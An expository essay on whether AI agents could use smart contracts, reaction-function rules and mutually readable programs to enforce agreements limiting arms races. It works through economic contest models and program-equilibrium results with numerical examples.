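# Code-enforced agreements to limit arming between AI agents

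## Why models of conflict assume that arming cannot be contracted away

A code-enforced agreement to limit arming is a bargain between rivals in which a computer program, rather than a court or police force, enforces each side's promise not to build up the means of taking what the other has. AI agents are natural candidates for such a bargain because they already act through software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online.

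Economists who model conflict mostly assume that rivals with no common authority over them cannot write an enforceable contract against arming, so the rivals spend resources on weapons that both would rather do without. If the same holds for AI agents, they may waste a good deal of what they could produce. The argument for this assumption treats several difficulties as one, and software might solve some, all or none of them.

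### Producing and taking

People can make a living by producing goods or by taking what others have produced. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth called self-interested action "contract" when the people it affects consent and "war" when they do not. Vilfredo Pareto drew a similar distinction in 1906. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) open *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* with both passages and complain that economists then spent more than a century studying contract and left war out.

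One early exception was the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1954 built the choice between producing and taking into a mathematical model because he thought it important for understanding economic development. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, believe he was the first economist to do so, but report that this part of his work, unlike his econometrics, had no discernible impact. The subject took hold only from around 1990, largely through Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

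Economists in this tradition use "appropriation" to mean taking by seizure or by threat. Arming means spending resources on the capacity to seize or defend, and "guns" is the usual word for whatever that spending buys, which need not be weapons. Skaperdas and Vaidya apply the same models to lobbying and lawsuits, where each side also pays for inputs that work against the other side's. For two AI agents, guns might be computing power that each reserves for breaking into the other's accounts or protecting its own.

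In this literature, anarchy means the absence of a higher authority, not chaos. Skaperdas's *Anarchy* (2005) uses the word for a setting with no laws, courts or police to enforce contracts from outside. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) describes it as a spontaneous order in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Relations between states are the standard example. Two AI agents could be in much the same position if their owners live under different governments, or if no court can find those owners.

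### Two agents and a prize of 100

To study arming, economists need a rule that turns both sides' guns into each side's chance of winning. They call such a rule a contest success function. The most common one is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study competition for political favours:

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

Here G1 and G2 are the two sides' guns, and p1 is the first side's chance of winning. If neither side has guns, each has a chance of one half. The number m is the decisiveness of conflict, meaning how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. If one side has 30 guns and the other has 10, the better-armed side wins about 63% of the time with m = 0.5, 75% with m = 1, and 90% with m = 2. According to *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum that the participants need to survive.

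Garfinkel and Skaperdas put the ratio form to work in a simple model. Two identical agents both want a resource worth V. Each decides how many guns to buy, at a cost of 1 apiece, and each pays for its guns whether it wins or loses. Both are risk-neutral, which means that an even chance of 100 is worth the same to them as a sure 50. The first agent's expected payoff is then

p1 × V − G1

and the second agent's has the same form. Each agent keeps buying until one more gun adds exactly as much to its expected winnings as the gun costs. For the first agent that condition is

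V × m × G1^(m−1) × G2^m / (G1^m + G2^m)^2 = 1

Since the agents are identical, they end up with the same number of guns. Writing G for both G1 and G2 shrinks the left-hand side to mV/4G, which gives

G = mV/4

as each agent's arms, and V/2 − mV/4 as each agent's net payoff. A richer prize therefore brings more arming, and so does a more decisive technology of conflict.

Now let the prize be 100 and let m = 1. Each agent spends 25 on arms and has an even chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth 50, so each agent nets 25. If neither had armed, each would have netted 50, either from the same even chance or by agreeing to split the prize. Together, the agents spend half the value of the prize on arms that leave their chances unchanged.

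The agents stay at this pair of choices because it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. If its rival kept 25, an agent would net about 23 by cutting its arms to 16 or raising them to 36, and nothing by disarming completely.

The agents can promise each other to disarm, but a gun is worth more when the rival has none. Under the ratio form, any arms at all win the whole prize against an unarmed rival. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, describes a jump in which the smallest commitment of resources raises a side's success from 50% to 100%. In the example, an agent that bought a single gun would net 99, and the rival that kept its promise would get nothing.

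Partial disarmament has the same problem in a milder form. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, an agent facing a rival with G2 guns profits most by holding 10√G2 − G2 guns. The table below applies this formula to different promised levels of arms. In each row, both agents promise the same level, and then one cheats in the most profitable way.

| Arms each agent promises | Each nets if both comply | Cheater's arms | Cheater nets | Other agent nets |
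|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 16 | 34 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| 4 | 46 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| 1 | 49 | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| 0 | 50 | just above 0 | almost 100 | 0 |

A promise to cut arming from 25 to 16 is nearly safe because an agent gains only 2 by breaking it, whereas breaking a promise to disarm completely gains it almost 50. So the better an agreement would be for both agents, the more each would gain by breaking it.

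The same pattern appears when the agents have to produce what they fight over. In the model economists call guns versus butter, each agent starts with a secure resource R, divides it between guns and production, and then contests the combined output. Equally productive agents each spend G = mR/(m+1) on guns. At m = 1 that is half of R, so if both start with 50, each spends 25 on guns and expects to end up with 25.

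### Does peace always fail?

Much of this depends on the ratio form, and Hirshleifer did not think the ratio form was always right. He called it a crucial flaw of the ratio model that peace can never be an equilibrium in it, since peace does sometimes occur in the world. His alternative makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' guns:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1)))

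The number k now measures decisiveness. Under this formula an unarmed side keeps some chance of success, so a rival's first gun no longer wins everything. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is 100 and k = 0.04. If neither side has arms, a first gun raises its owner's chance from 50% to about 51%. That gain is worth about 1, which is what the gun costs, and further guns are worth less, so neither side has a reason to arm and each nets 50 without any contract. If k doubles, the first gun is worth about 2 and the peace breaks down. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) later analysed the difference form in full and found that its unique equilibrium can be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

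The formula that suits AI agents may depend on the conditions of their conflict. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit idealised conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that stay equally effective throughout. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and the victors tire. An agent has something like a refuge if it keeps backups that its rival cannot find, but not if the two are fighting for control of a single account. There is little evidence to help choose between the forms, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions for any kind of conflict when they wrote in 2007. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the failure of peace as a law about rivals in general. But the ratio form remains the standard choice in the field, and it sets the harder test for any agreement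 to disarm.

### The argument against a contract

If both agents would gain 25 from disarming, one might expect them to sign a contract and be done with it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas rule this out near the start of their analysis, in a few sentences. Step by step, their reasoning comes to this:

1. A promise to disarm changes what the agents do only if breaking it costs them something.
2. Under anarchy no outside authority can impose that cost, so the agents must impose it on each other.
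3. The power to impose a cost on an unwilling party comes, in the end, from a credible threat of force.
4. A credible threat of force requires arms.
5. So a contract that removed the agents' arms would also remove the only thing that made them keep it.

The numbers above imply that some loss is unavoidable, at least for agents that meet only once. Rivals who expect to meet again may restrain themselves for the sake of later gains. Skaperdas accepts this but warns that a longer time horizon can also make conflict worse, and can even lead to open war when victory would remove the rival for good.

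Under anarchy, agents must enforce their own agreements. This is close to a definition of anarchy, so there is little to dispute in it, though one can dispute whether a given pair of agents lives under anarchy.

The argument's link between enforcement and force can be contested. Skaperdas holds that it applies to ordinary contracts too, since a court's judgment is effective because the state can collect by force if necessary. This is plausible when an enforcer has to take something from a party that wants to keep it, but much less so when the enforcer already holds it. Neither Skaperdas nor Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider that case at this point, and they have no particular reason to, since their examples are mostly states, tribes and warlords.

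The conclusion counts against a contract that abolishes arms altogether, but not against one under which both agents keep a few guns and use them to punish cheating. Garfinkel and Skaperdas expect armed rivals to settle more often than they fight, with their guns both shaping and enforcing the terms, and they go on to ask how agents under anarchy might limit their arming. Skaperdas describes the impossibility of contracts against arming as the starting point of the approach. That seems right, because the impossibility is a reasoned assumption that nobody has proved for every possible enforcer.

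Skaperdas and Vaidya place actual societies somewhere between a war of all against all and what Thomas Schelling called the "cross-my-heart" society, where crossing one's heart is a perfect commitment and everyone enjoys perfect security at no cost. Whether code could move AI agents towards the cross-my-heart society depends on what prevents them from making such commitments.

### Three obstacles in one assumption

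In one of his numerical examples, Skaperdas attributes the arming to "incomplete contracting on arming", a phrase that covers at least three different obstacles to contracting.

One obstacle is that no one can enforce the agreement. Suppose each agent can see exactly how many guns the other has, and both agree on what a gun is. If one agent cheats, the other sees it but has no one to turn to, so it can only arm in response. The economists' argument about force concerns only this obstacle.

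Another obstacle is that arms can be hidden. Even an honest judge with the power to fine any cheat cannot fine an agent for guns that nobody has seen. This problem is severe under the ratio form, because small violations matter most when the agents have the fewest arms. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, one hidden gun gains its owner 49 if both agents had promised to hold none, about 16 if they had promised to hold one each, and only about half a point if they had promised to hold 16 each. Complete disarmament would therefore need almost perfect inspection, while a modest reduction could work despite a good deal of error.

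The last obstacle is defining what counts as arms. Even if the judge could see everything the agents do, the contract would still have to state what it forbids, and many useful things can also serve as weapons. An agent can buy computing power for research and later use it for an attack. If the contract limits computing power but not knowledge of flaws in a rival's software, an agent can arm itself without breaking the contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some relevant actions or circumstances unspecified, or relies on facts that no one can verify.

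Even with an enforcer, a contract cannot limit arms that no one can observe, or arms that its terms do not cover, however visible they are. It therefore matters whether code is supposed to enforce the contract, make arms observable, or make the terms more complete.

### What a program could supply

A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. The ledger is usually a blockchain, a record that many computers share so that no single party can easily rewrite it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, agent A promises agent B a payment under certain conditions by writing the promise as a smart contract and putting it on a blockchain, where B can read and verify the code. Chan and colleagues see no need to alter the core technology for AI agents, because two humans could use it in the same way.

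Escrow is a much older device in which the parties place assets under someone else's control until agreed conditions determine who receives them. A house buyer, for example, may leave the payment with a third party, who passes it to the seller once the sale goes through. In a smart contract, the program holds and releases the assets instead of a third party.

To limit arming, each agent could pay a sum into a smart contract before the contest begins. The contract returns the money if the agent stays unarmed and gives it to the rival if the agent arms. Chan and colleagues have roughly this kind of bargain in mind when they suggest that agents could agree to refrain from risky activities as long as others do the same.

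The program can fill the role of the missing enforcer because it already holds the penalty money and needs no weapons to collect it. A defender of the economists' view may reply that force still matters, because the ledger's computers sit in buildings and a well-armed agent might attack the program instead of its rival. That is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it no longer claims that enforcement against arms is impossible under anarchy, only that an attacker may be able to overpower the ledger. Whether an attacker can do so may vary from ledger to ledger, so no general argument about anarchy can settle it.

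Chan and colleagues think smart contracts are limited mainly by the kinds of transaction a blockchain can carry out. Many agreements depend on facts outside the ledger, such as the physical condition of a building, and they judge smart contracts inapplicable without a reliable digital connection to those facts. Whether a rival has bought guns is usually such a fact, so a smart contract cannot observe it without that connection. Even a program that moves money promptly and impartially will do so on a false report if it receives one.

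Code enforces only the conditions written into it, so it doesn't add to the list of forbidden arms. An agent that arms with something not on the list gets its money back.

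## Commitments that make one agent's arming depend on the other's

An agent that promises to stay unarmed whatever happens gives its rival a reason to buy one gun and take everything. It would be safer to promise to stay unarmed only as long as the rival does, and to arm otherwise. But in the contest described above, the agents choose their arms at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice, and nothing makes either keep its promise.

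*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions two ways to get cooperation in a game that is played only once. Outside incentives, such as a forfeited deposit, can change the payoffs, or the agents' conditional promises can be made binding. Game theorists have designed two kinds of binding conditional promise. In one, each agent submits a rule that sets its own level of arms based on the other's. In the other, each agent submits a program that reads the other's program.

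### Rules that react to the other side's arms

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study the design with rules. A reaction function is a binding rule that fixes an agent's action for every action the other might take. They sketch how two or more agents could use such rules on a blockchain:

1. Each agent deploys a smart contract that contains its reaction function, and places a deposit in it that caps what the rule can spend.
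2. A coordinating contract collects the rules and the deposits.
3. The coordinating contract computes a fixed point, meaning a set of actions in which each agent does exactly what its rule prescribes against the others.
4. It carries out those actions with the deposited money and returns the rest.

No agent can change its rule after deploying it. The agents' reactions to each other are computed before any of them spends anything, so it no longer matters that they move at the same time.

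A pair of rules can have one fixed point, several or none. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a pair of rules by the fixed point it likes best, and that any fixed point is better than none. They call the pair a reaction-function equilibrium if one fixed point is at least as good for both players as every other, so that the players agree on which outcome to expect, and neither player can do better by changing only its own rule. If players could submit only constant rules, which prescribe the same action whatever the other player does, this would be ordinary Nash equilibrium.

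To tell whether an agent could gain by switching to another rule, it is enough to check the constant rules, under which it always holds the same number of arms. If an agent would gain from a more elaborate rule that leaves it holding 10 guns, a rule of always holding 10 guns would make the same outcome available.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that every game with finitely many actions has a reaction-function equilibrium. They do this by having the players move in turn, solving that game backwards from the last move, and converting each player's plan into a rule. Such an equilibrium need not reduce arming. If one agent commits to a fixed number of guns and the other gives its best reply, the first does best by choosing 25 and the second also chooses 25, which is the same outcome as without a contract. To do better, the agents have to choose their rules more carefully.

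### Disarmament as an equilibrium

Gudmundsson and Hougaard do not discuss arming, but their theory applies easily to the running example with its prize of 100. As before, an agent's best reply to a rival with g guns is √(100g) − g. Let both agents commit to the following rule:

- If the other agent has no arms, hold none.
- If it has g guns, hold √(100g) − g, or none if g is above 100.

The rules have exactly two fixed points. One is zero arms on both sides, because each rule gives zero when the other agent has zero. The other is 25 guns each, because √2500 − 25 = 25. If both agents are armed, G1 + G2 must equal both √(100G1) and √(100G2), so G1 and G2 must be equal, and the only positive solution is 25. One agent cannot be armed while the other is unarmed, because the armed agent's rule would then require zero arms. Each agent nets 50 at the unarmed fixed point and 25 at the armed one,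 so both prefer the unarmed one.

Now suppose that one agent departs from the rule and commits to g guns regardless. The other agent's rule replies with √(100g) − g, which brings the total to √(100g). The departing agent therefore nets

100 × g/√(100g) − g = √(100g) − g

The table shows what happens at different values of g.

| Departing agent's arms | Arms the rule replies with | Departing agent nets | Other agent nets |
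|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single gun would net 99 against a rival that had promised to disarm unconditionally. Against this rule it nets 9. No amount of arms brings the departing agent more than 25, and by keeping to the rule it gets 50. Disarmament is therefore an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. (The theory assumes finitely many actions, so strictly speaking guns should come in whole units up to some limit, such as 100. Rounding each reply to the best whole number changes neither the fixed points nor the ceiling of 25.)

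The rule departs from immediate self-interest only in committing an agent not to arm against an unarmed rival, and the whole gain comes from that commitment. If both agents committed to their best reply in every case, they would arm even against an unarmed rival, and the only fixed point would be 25 guns each. A small deposit is enough to back the rule, since it never calls for more than 25 guns.

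Because there are two fixed points, the coordinating contract has to pick the right one. Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest that for well-behaved rules it can use a simple procedure, which runs a set of actions through the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. With the rule above, the procedure stays at zero arms if it starts there. If it starts from one gun each, it moves to 9, then 21, then 25, and stops at the outcome both agents wanted to avoid. So the agents need to check how the contract searches as well as which rules it has received.

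An agent could also try to sabotage the computation, for example by submitting a rule to hold one gun if the other agent has none, and none if the other agent has any. This rule has no fixed point when paired with the disarmament rule. Gudmundsson and Hougaard rank such failures below every other outcome, which they describe as a modelling convention rather than a punishment that anyone imposes. For rivals in a contest, it seems more natural to assume that a failed contract leaves them to arm as usual and net 25 each. Disarmament still holds under that assumption, because a saboteur would give up 50 to get 25.

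### Threats an agent can afford

According to Gudmundsson and Hougaard, reaction functions can support an outcome between two players if and only if it gives each player at least its maxmin payoff, the most that player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. If each agent in the example can buy up to 100 guns, that payoff is zero, because the only way to be sure of not losing money is to buy nothing. A very wide range of outcomes meets this condition, including disarmament but also one agent holding 30 guns and the other 10, which nets them 45 and 15. Commitment alone therefore does not determine which division they end up with. With four or more players, or three players with at least three actions each, every outcome can be supported. Gudmundsson and Hougaard treat this as a defect and call the rules that produce it highly artificial.

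Their proof for two players relies on extreme threats. Each player does its part if the other does, and otherwise does whatever hurts the other most. In the arming game, that means responding to even one gun with 100. A cheat with 25 guns would then lose 5, but the punisher would lose 20, since it would spend 100 to win 80. A binding rule makes such a threat credible, but an agent might still hesitate to sign it because the rival could be malicious or make a mistake.

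Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore look for safe reaction functions, meaning those whose reply always gives the agent at least its maxmin payoff, whatever the other players do. The disarmament rule is safe. An agent using it nets 50 against an unarmed rival and (10 − √g)², which is never below zero, against a rival with g guns, up to 100. The threat of 100 guns is not safe. Gudmundsson and Hougaard also prove that if a game has any safe equilibrium, it has an efficient one, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting another. They give an example of a game with no safe equilibrium, but in the arming game mutual disarmament is both safe and efficient.

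### Programs that read each other

In the other design, each agent submits a program that receives the rival's source code and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs in which no player gains by changing only its own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. Later writers also call the setting an open-source game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which is about language models as players, uses this term.

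Most results on program equilibrium concern games with two actions. To apply them, suppose each agent in the example can hold either no guns or 25. Each cell shows what the agent nets, then what its rival nets.

| | Rival holds 0 | Rival holds 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds 0 | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| Agent holds 25 | 75, 0 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gains 25 by arming, whatever its rival does, but if both arm, each ends up 25 worse off than if neither had. Cooperating here means staying unarmed, and defecting means holding 25 guns.

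Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for a result showing that threats can sustain almost any reasonable outcome. In the version given by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if the players have strategies that produce those payoffs and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Mutual disarmament qualifies, since neither agent can hold the other below 25 in this table.

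Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a similar result in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). Critch, Dennis and Russell explain how the two frameworks differ in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Tennenholtz's programs can make random choices as they run. In the framework of Kalai et al., the programs are deterministic, but their designers can choose among them at random and decide whether to reveal them. Kalai et al. had human institutions in mind, such as firms that compete on price or sign legal contracts.

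These theorems show that suitable programs exist, but whether anyone could use them depends on how one program decides that another is trustworthy, which the theorems don't address.

### Exact copies

The simplest method is for a program to check whether its rival is a copy of itself. In the arming game, such a program would hold no guns if the rival's code is identical to its own, and 25 guns otherwise. Two copies disarm and net 50 each. An agent that submits any other program faces 25 guns and nets at most 25, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014) call the program CliqueBot and find versions of it in earlier work by Howard and McAfee, as well as in Tennenholtz's paper.

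The method fails if the two programs differ in any way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. The original program defects against a copy with an added comment. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but Barasz and colleagues consider that brittle too, because someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

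This matters most when strangers write their programs separately, because they will almost never produce the same text. Two rivals negotiating a treaty can agree on a shared text, as the parties to a contract do, though they would have to agree on a new one after every software update.

Reaction functions avoid the problem because they respond to actions. Two rules that prescribe the same arms are the same reaction function, even if they are written differently. Gudmundsson and Hougaard add that in a game with two players and two actions, each player has only four possible reaction functions but infinitely many possible programs. However, agents using reaction functions need a coordinating contract to compute the outcome, whereas programs that read each other can act without one.

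### Cooperation by proof

A program can also search for a mathematical proof of what its rival will do. Barasz and colleagues call the basic version FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It can therefore cooperate with programs whose code is very different from its own.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's, so it isn't obvious that either search will ever succeed. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. The theorem concerns proof systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument for two FairBots in the arming game runs as follows:

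1. Let P be the statement that both programs stay unarmed.
2. If P had a proof, each program would find it and stay unarmed, which would make P true. The proof system can establish this much just from the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
4. Both programs find the proof and stay unarmed.

The derivation in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds the assumption that the proof system is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Soundness also protects FairBot from exploitation, because FairBot disarms only after proving that its rival will disarm too.

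FairBot disarms when its rival disarms unconditionally, even though it could exploit that rival by arming. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity and design a second program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a rival that would cooperate with anyone. PrudentBot would help a disarmament agreement by giving other agents a reason to make their disarmament conditional, but it would also exploit the most peaceful agents, those that disarm unconditionally.

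A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch and colleagues study a version that looks only at proofs of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and show that two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two copies would do, about 95% guessed that they would defect.

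The mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD sounds like the more peaceful of the two programs. The argument from Löb's theorem also applies to defection. A proof that both will arm would make both arm, so such a proof exists, and both programs find it. An agent that stays unarmed until it can prove that the other will arm could therefore end up in the arms race its designer wanted to avoid.

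CUPOD can do even worse against a suspicious rival. Critch and colleagues conjectured that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC while DUPOC defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof there gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image, such as CUPOD and DUPOC, always take opposite actions against each other. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, CUPOD must be the one that cooperates, and in the arming game it would lose the whole prize.

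If the limit on proof length is too low, a program misses facts that are easy to prove. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because 10 characters are too few to write down the proof of this. With a limit of a billion, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. The search is also slow, because the time needed to go through every possible string grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that a program could finish in a fraction of a second by trying the right proof first, but then its designer has to know which proof the program will need. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer to check their proofs of what these programs would do, but they did not run the programs, because the searches are impractical.

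Some good behaviour may have no short proof. Suppose an agent stays unarmed only because it has searched for something and failed to find it. To verify this, a rival must prove that the search fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than anything the search covered. For some pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

The opponent's code may also be impossible to analyse. Cooper and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove much about the output of a large neural network, and most current AI agents are built around one. A proof of disarmament would probably have to be about something smaller, such as a simple program that controls the network's access to anything it could use as arms.

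### Cooperation by simulation

If a program can't prove what its rival will do, it can run the rival's code to find out. But if both programs simply do this, neither finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

Caspar Oesterheld published a remedy in 2019. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, his program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. When two such programs interact, the chain of simulations soon reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain copies it. With ε at 0.1, the chain averages nine simulations.

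The random step lets an agent that always arms catch its rival unarmed with probability ε. With the payoffs in the table above and ε at 0.1, that agent nets 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 25 = 30, which is more than the 25 it would get from ordinary arming but still well short of 50. The program works however its opponent's code is written, even if nobody can interpret that code. However, it must be able to run the code, and the opponent must be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction.

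The remedy fails with three or more agents. If each program simulates two others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, picked at random, prevents this growth, but a program that sees its opponent arm can't tell whether that opponent armed unprovoked or was punishing another agent.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting each program draw the depth of its simulations in advance and pass a smaller depth to each program it simulates. The process then always ends, and it ends in reasonable time if the programs store results they have already computed. When all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, they can support any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

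Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't support everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. A program can arrange to misbehave occasionally, in a way that is the same in every simulation and in the real run. Its opponents then detect the misbehaviour no more often than it happens. Because they draw their random numbers separately, they also can't match their punishment to the occasions when it happens. In some games, this makes cheating worthwhile.

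The arming game with two choices does not have this problem. In it, an agent's own guns always add 25 to its payoff, and its rival's guns always subtract 50. Cooper and colleagues prove that shared random numbers are unnecessary in games where each player's effect on the payoffs is independent of the others' in this way. Their proof does not cover the full game, in which agents can hold any number of guns and the value of one more depends on how many the rival has.

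These commitments assume that every program eventually stops. Cooper and colleagues restrict the programs they allow so that no agent can gain by using one that runs forever. In practice, the agents would need to agree on a time limit and on what happens to an agent whose program exceeds it.

### When programs see only part of each other

An agent may refuse to show its rival all of its code, because the code could reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses that the rival could attack. Duclaux and colleagues study how far program equilibrium still works when each program receives only partial information about the other, in the form of probabilities for the programs its rival might have submitted.

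A player has undetectable deviations, in their terms, if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. Their main theorem on this point is that if both players have such deviations, the only outcomes that single, non-random programs can sustain in equilibrium are those that ordinary actions could sustain without programs. In the arming example, that means 25 guns each. A program can respond only to what it can detect, so switching to a lookalike program that arms doesn't change the rival's response, and arming is as advantageous as before.

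The theorem applies even if an agent lets its rival test its program on any of a thousand situations but doesn't show the code. The agent could submit a program that stays unarmed in all thousand and arms in the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues mention this case and conclude that testing deters bad behaviour only if the program can't tell a test from the real interaction.

They also computed what happens between full secrecy and full openness, using a prisoner's dilemma and eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. They varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how probable it must be that the opponent is one a program would cooperate with before the program cooperates.

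Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information about how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population of programs reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14. At the highest level of caution, programs needed certainty before cooperating, which required full transparency.

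These numbers probably don't carry over to arming. They depend on eight simple programs, and on payoffs in which defecting against a cooperator gains a player half as much as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the arming table the two gains are equal, so the temptation to defect is relatively stronger. A few of the outcomes also rest on an unsettled assumption about proof lengths, and under the opposite assumption there is no single threshold. The general pattern is more believable: the more an agent stands to lose from trusting the wrong rival, the more it will want to see before it disarms.

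### Whether the program controls the arms

The theorems about programs and rules all assume that what an agent submits determines what the agent does. This is easy to arrange in the games Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider, where the players invest in something that benefits them all. The contract already holds their deposits, so it can make the investments itself.

Disarmament is harder because the contract has to prevent spending, not just carry it out. The contract can buy guns with an agent's deposit, but it cannot control money, computing power or tools the agent keeps elsewhere. An agent could submit the disarmament rule, wait for the contract to settle on zero arms for both sides, take back its deposit and buy one gun with other funds. It would net 99, just as it would against a rival that had promised to disarm unconditionally.

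The reasoning about undetectable deviations applies here too, although Duclaux and colleagues state their theorem for programs. Buying a gun outside its program changes what an agent does but not the program itself, so a rival that reads all the code learns nothing about the gun. If both agents can arm in this way, full transparency of the code does no more to limit arming than full secrecy, and they return to 25 guns each.

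Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, raise a similar concern about AI agents that adapt to each other's internal parameters. Such an agent needs proof that its opponent is running the parameters it reported. If the opponent wants to keep them private, the two may use a mediator to vouch for them, which gives the opponent a reason to bribe the mediator. Sun and colleagues also warn that a fully credible commitment can still go wrong if its inputs don't match the state of the world. A rule about arms faces both problems, since it has to bind everything its owner could arm with and respond to the arms its rival actually has.

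## How the resource is divided, and how commitment can be used to claim more of it

Two agents that cannot stop each other from arming can still agree not to fight. Fighting tends to destroy part of what both sides want, and its outcome is uncertain, so both usually do better by dividing the resource. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) adds that a winner who takes everything may have more land than it can use well, while the loser has too little. Skaperdas borrows Hirshleifer's term "armed peace" for a settlement in which rivals stay armed.

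Under some rules for dividing the resource, agents that plan to settle buy more guns than agents that plan to fight. This is because guns also improve an agent's bargaining position, by an amount that depends on the rule.

### Four endings to the same dispute

Suppose that a fight over the prize of 100, with m = 1, would destroy half of it. Economists write φ for the fraction of the resource that survives open conflict, so here φ = 0.5. The agents first buy their arms and then either fight or divide the prize, so they pay for the arms in both cases.

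If both agents expect to fight, they are in the same contest as before, but with a prize of 50. Each buys 12.5 guns, expects to win 25, and nets 12.5.

Suppose the agents expect to divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning a fight. The whole prize survives, so an extra gun brings a larger share of 100 instead of a better chance at 50. This makes guns worth twice as much, and each agent buys 25. Each receives 50 and nets 25. The agents are better off than if they had fought, but they have bought twice as many guns.

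Another rule starts from the threat point, meaning what each side would get if bargaining failed and they fought. Since the agents have already paid for their arms, the threat points are p1 × φV for the first agent and (1 − p1) × φV for the second. Fighting would give the two of them φV in total and settling gives them V, so a settlement produces a surplus of (1 − φ)V. If they split that surplus equally, the first agent receives

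p1 × φV + (1 − φ)V/2

For example, if the first agent has 30 guns and the second has 10, their threat points are 37.5 and 12.5. Each agent receives its threat point plus half of the surplus of 50, so they get 62.5 and 37.5. Dividing the resource in proportion to their chances of winning would have given them 75 and 25.

Under the surplus rule, the agents split half the prize equally, regardless of their arms, and only the division of the other half depends on guns. They therefore arm as they would for a prize of φV. At m = 1, the formula for the basic contest gives G = φV/4, or 12.5 guns each. They would hold as many in a war, but here the whole prize survives, so each agent nets 37.5.

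Finally, the agents could place the prize in an escrow contract that pays each of them half of it, regardless of how many guns they hold. They would then gain nothing from guns, so they wouldn't buy any.

| How the dispute ends | Arms per agent | Each receives | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 12.5 | 25 on average | 12.5 |
| Division by winning chances | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Equal split of the surplus over the threat point | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
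| Fixed half held in escrow | 0 | 50 | 50 |

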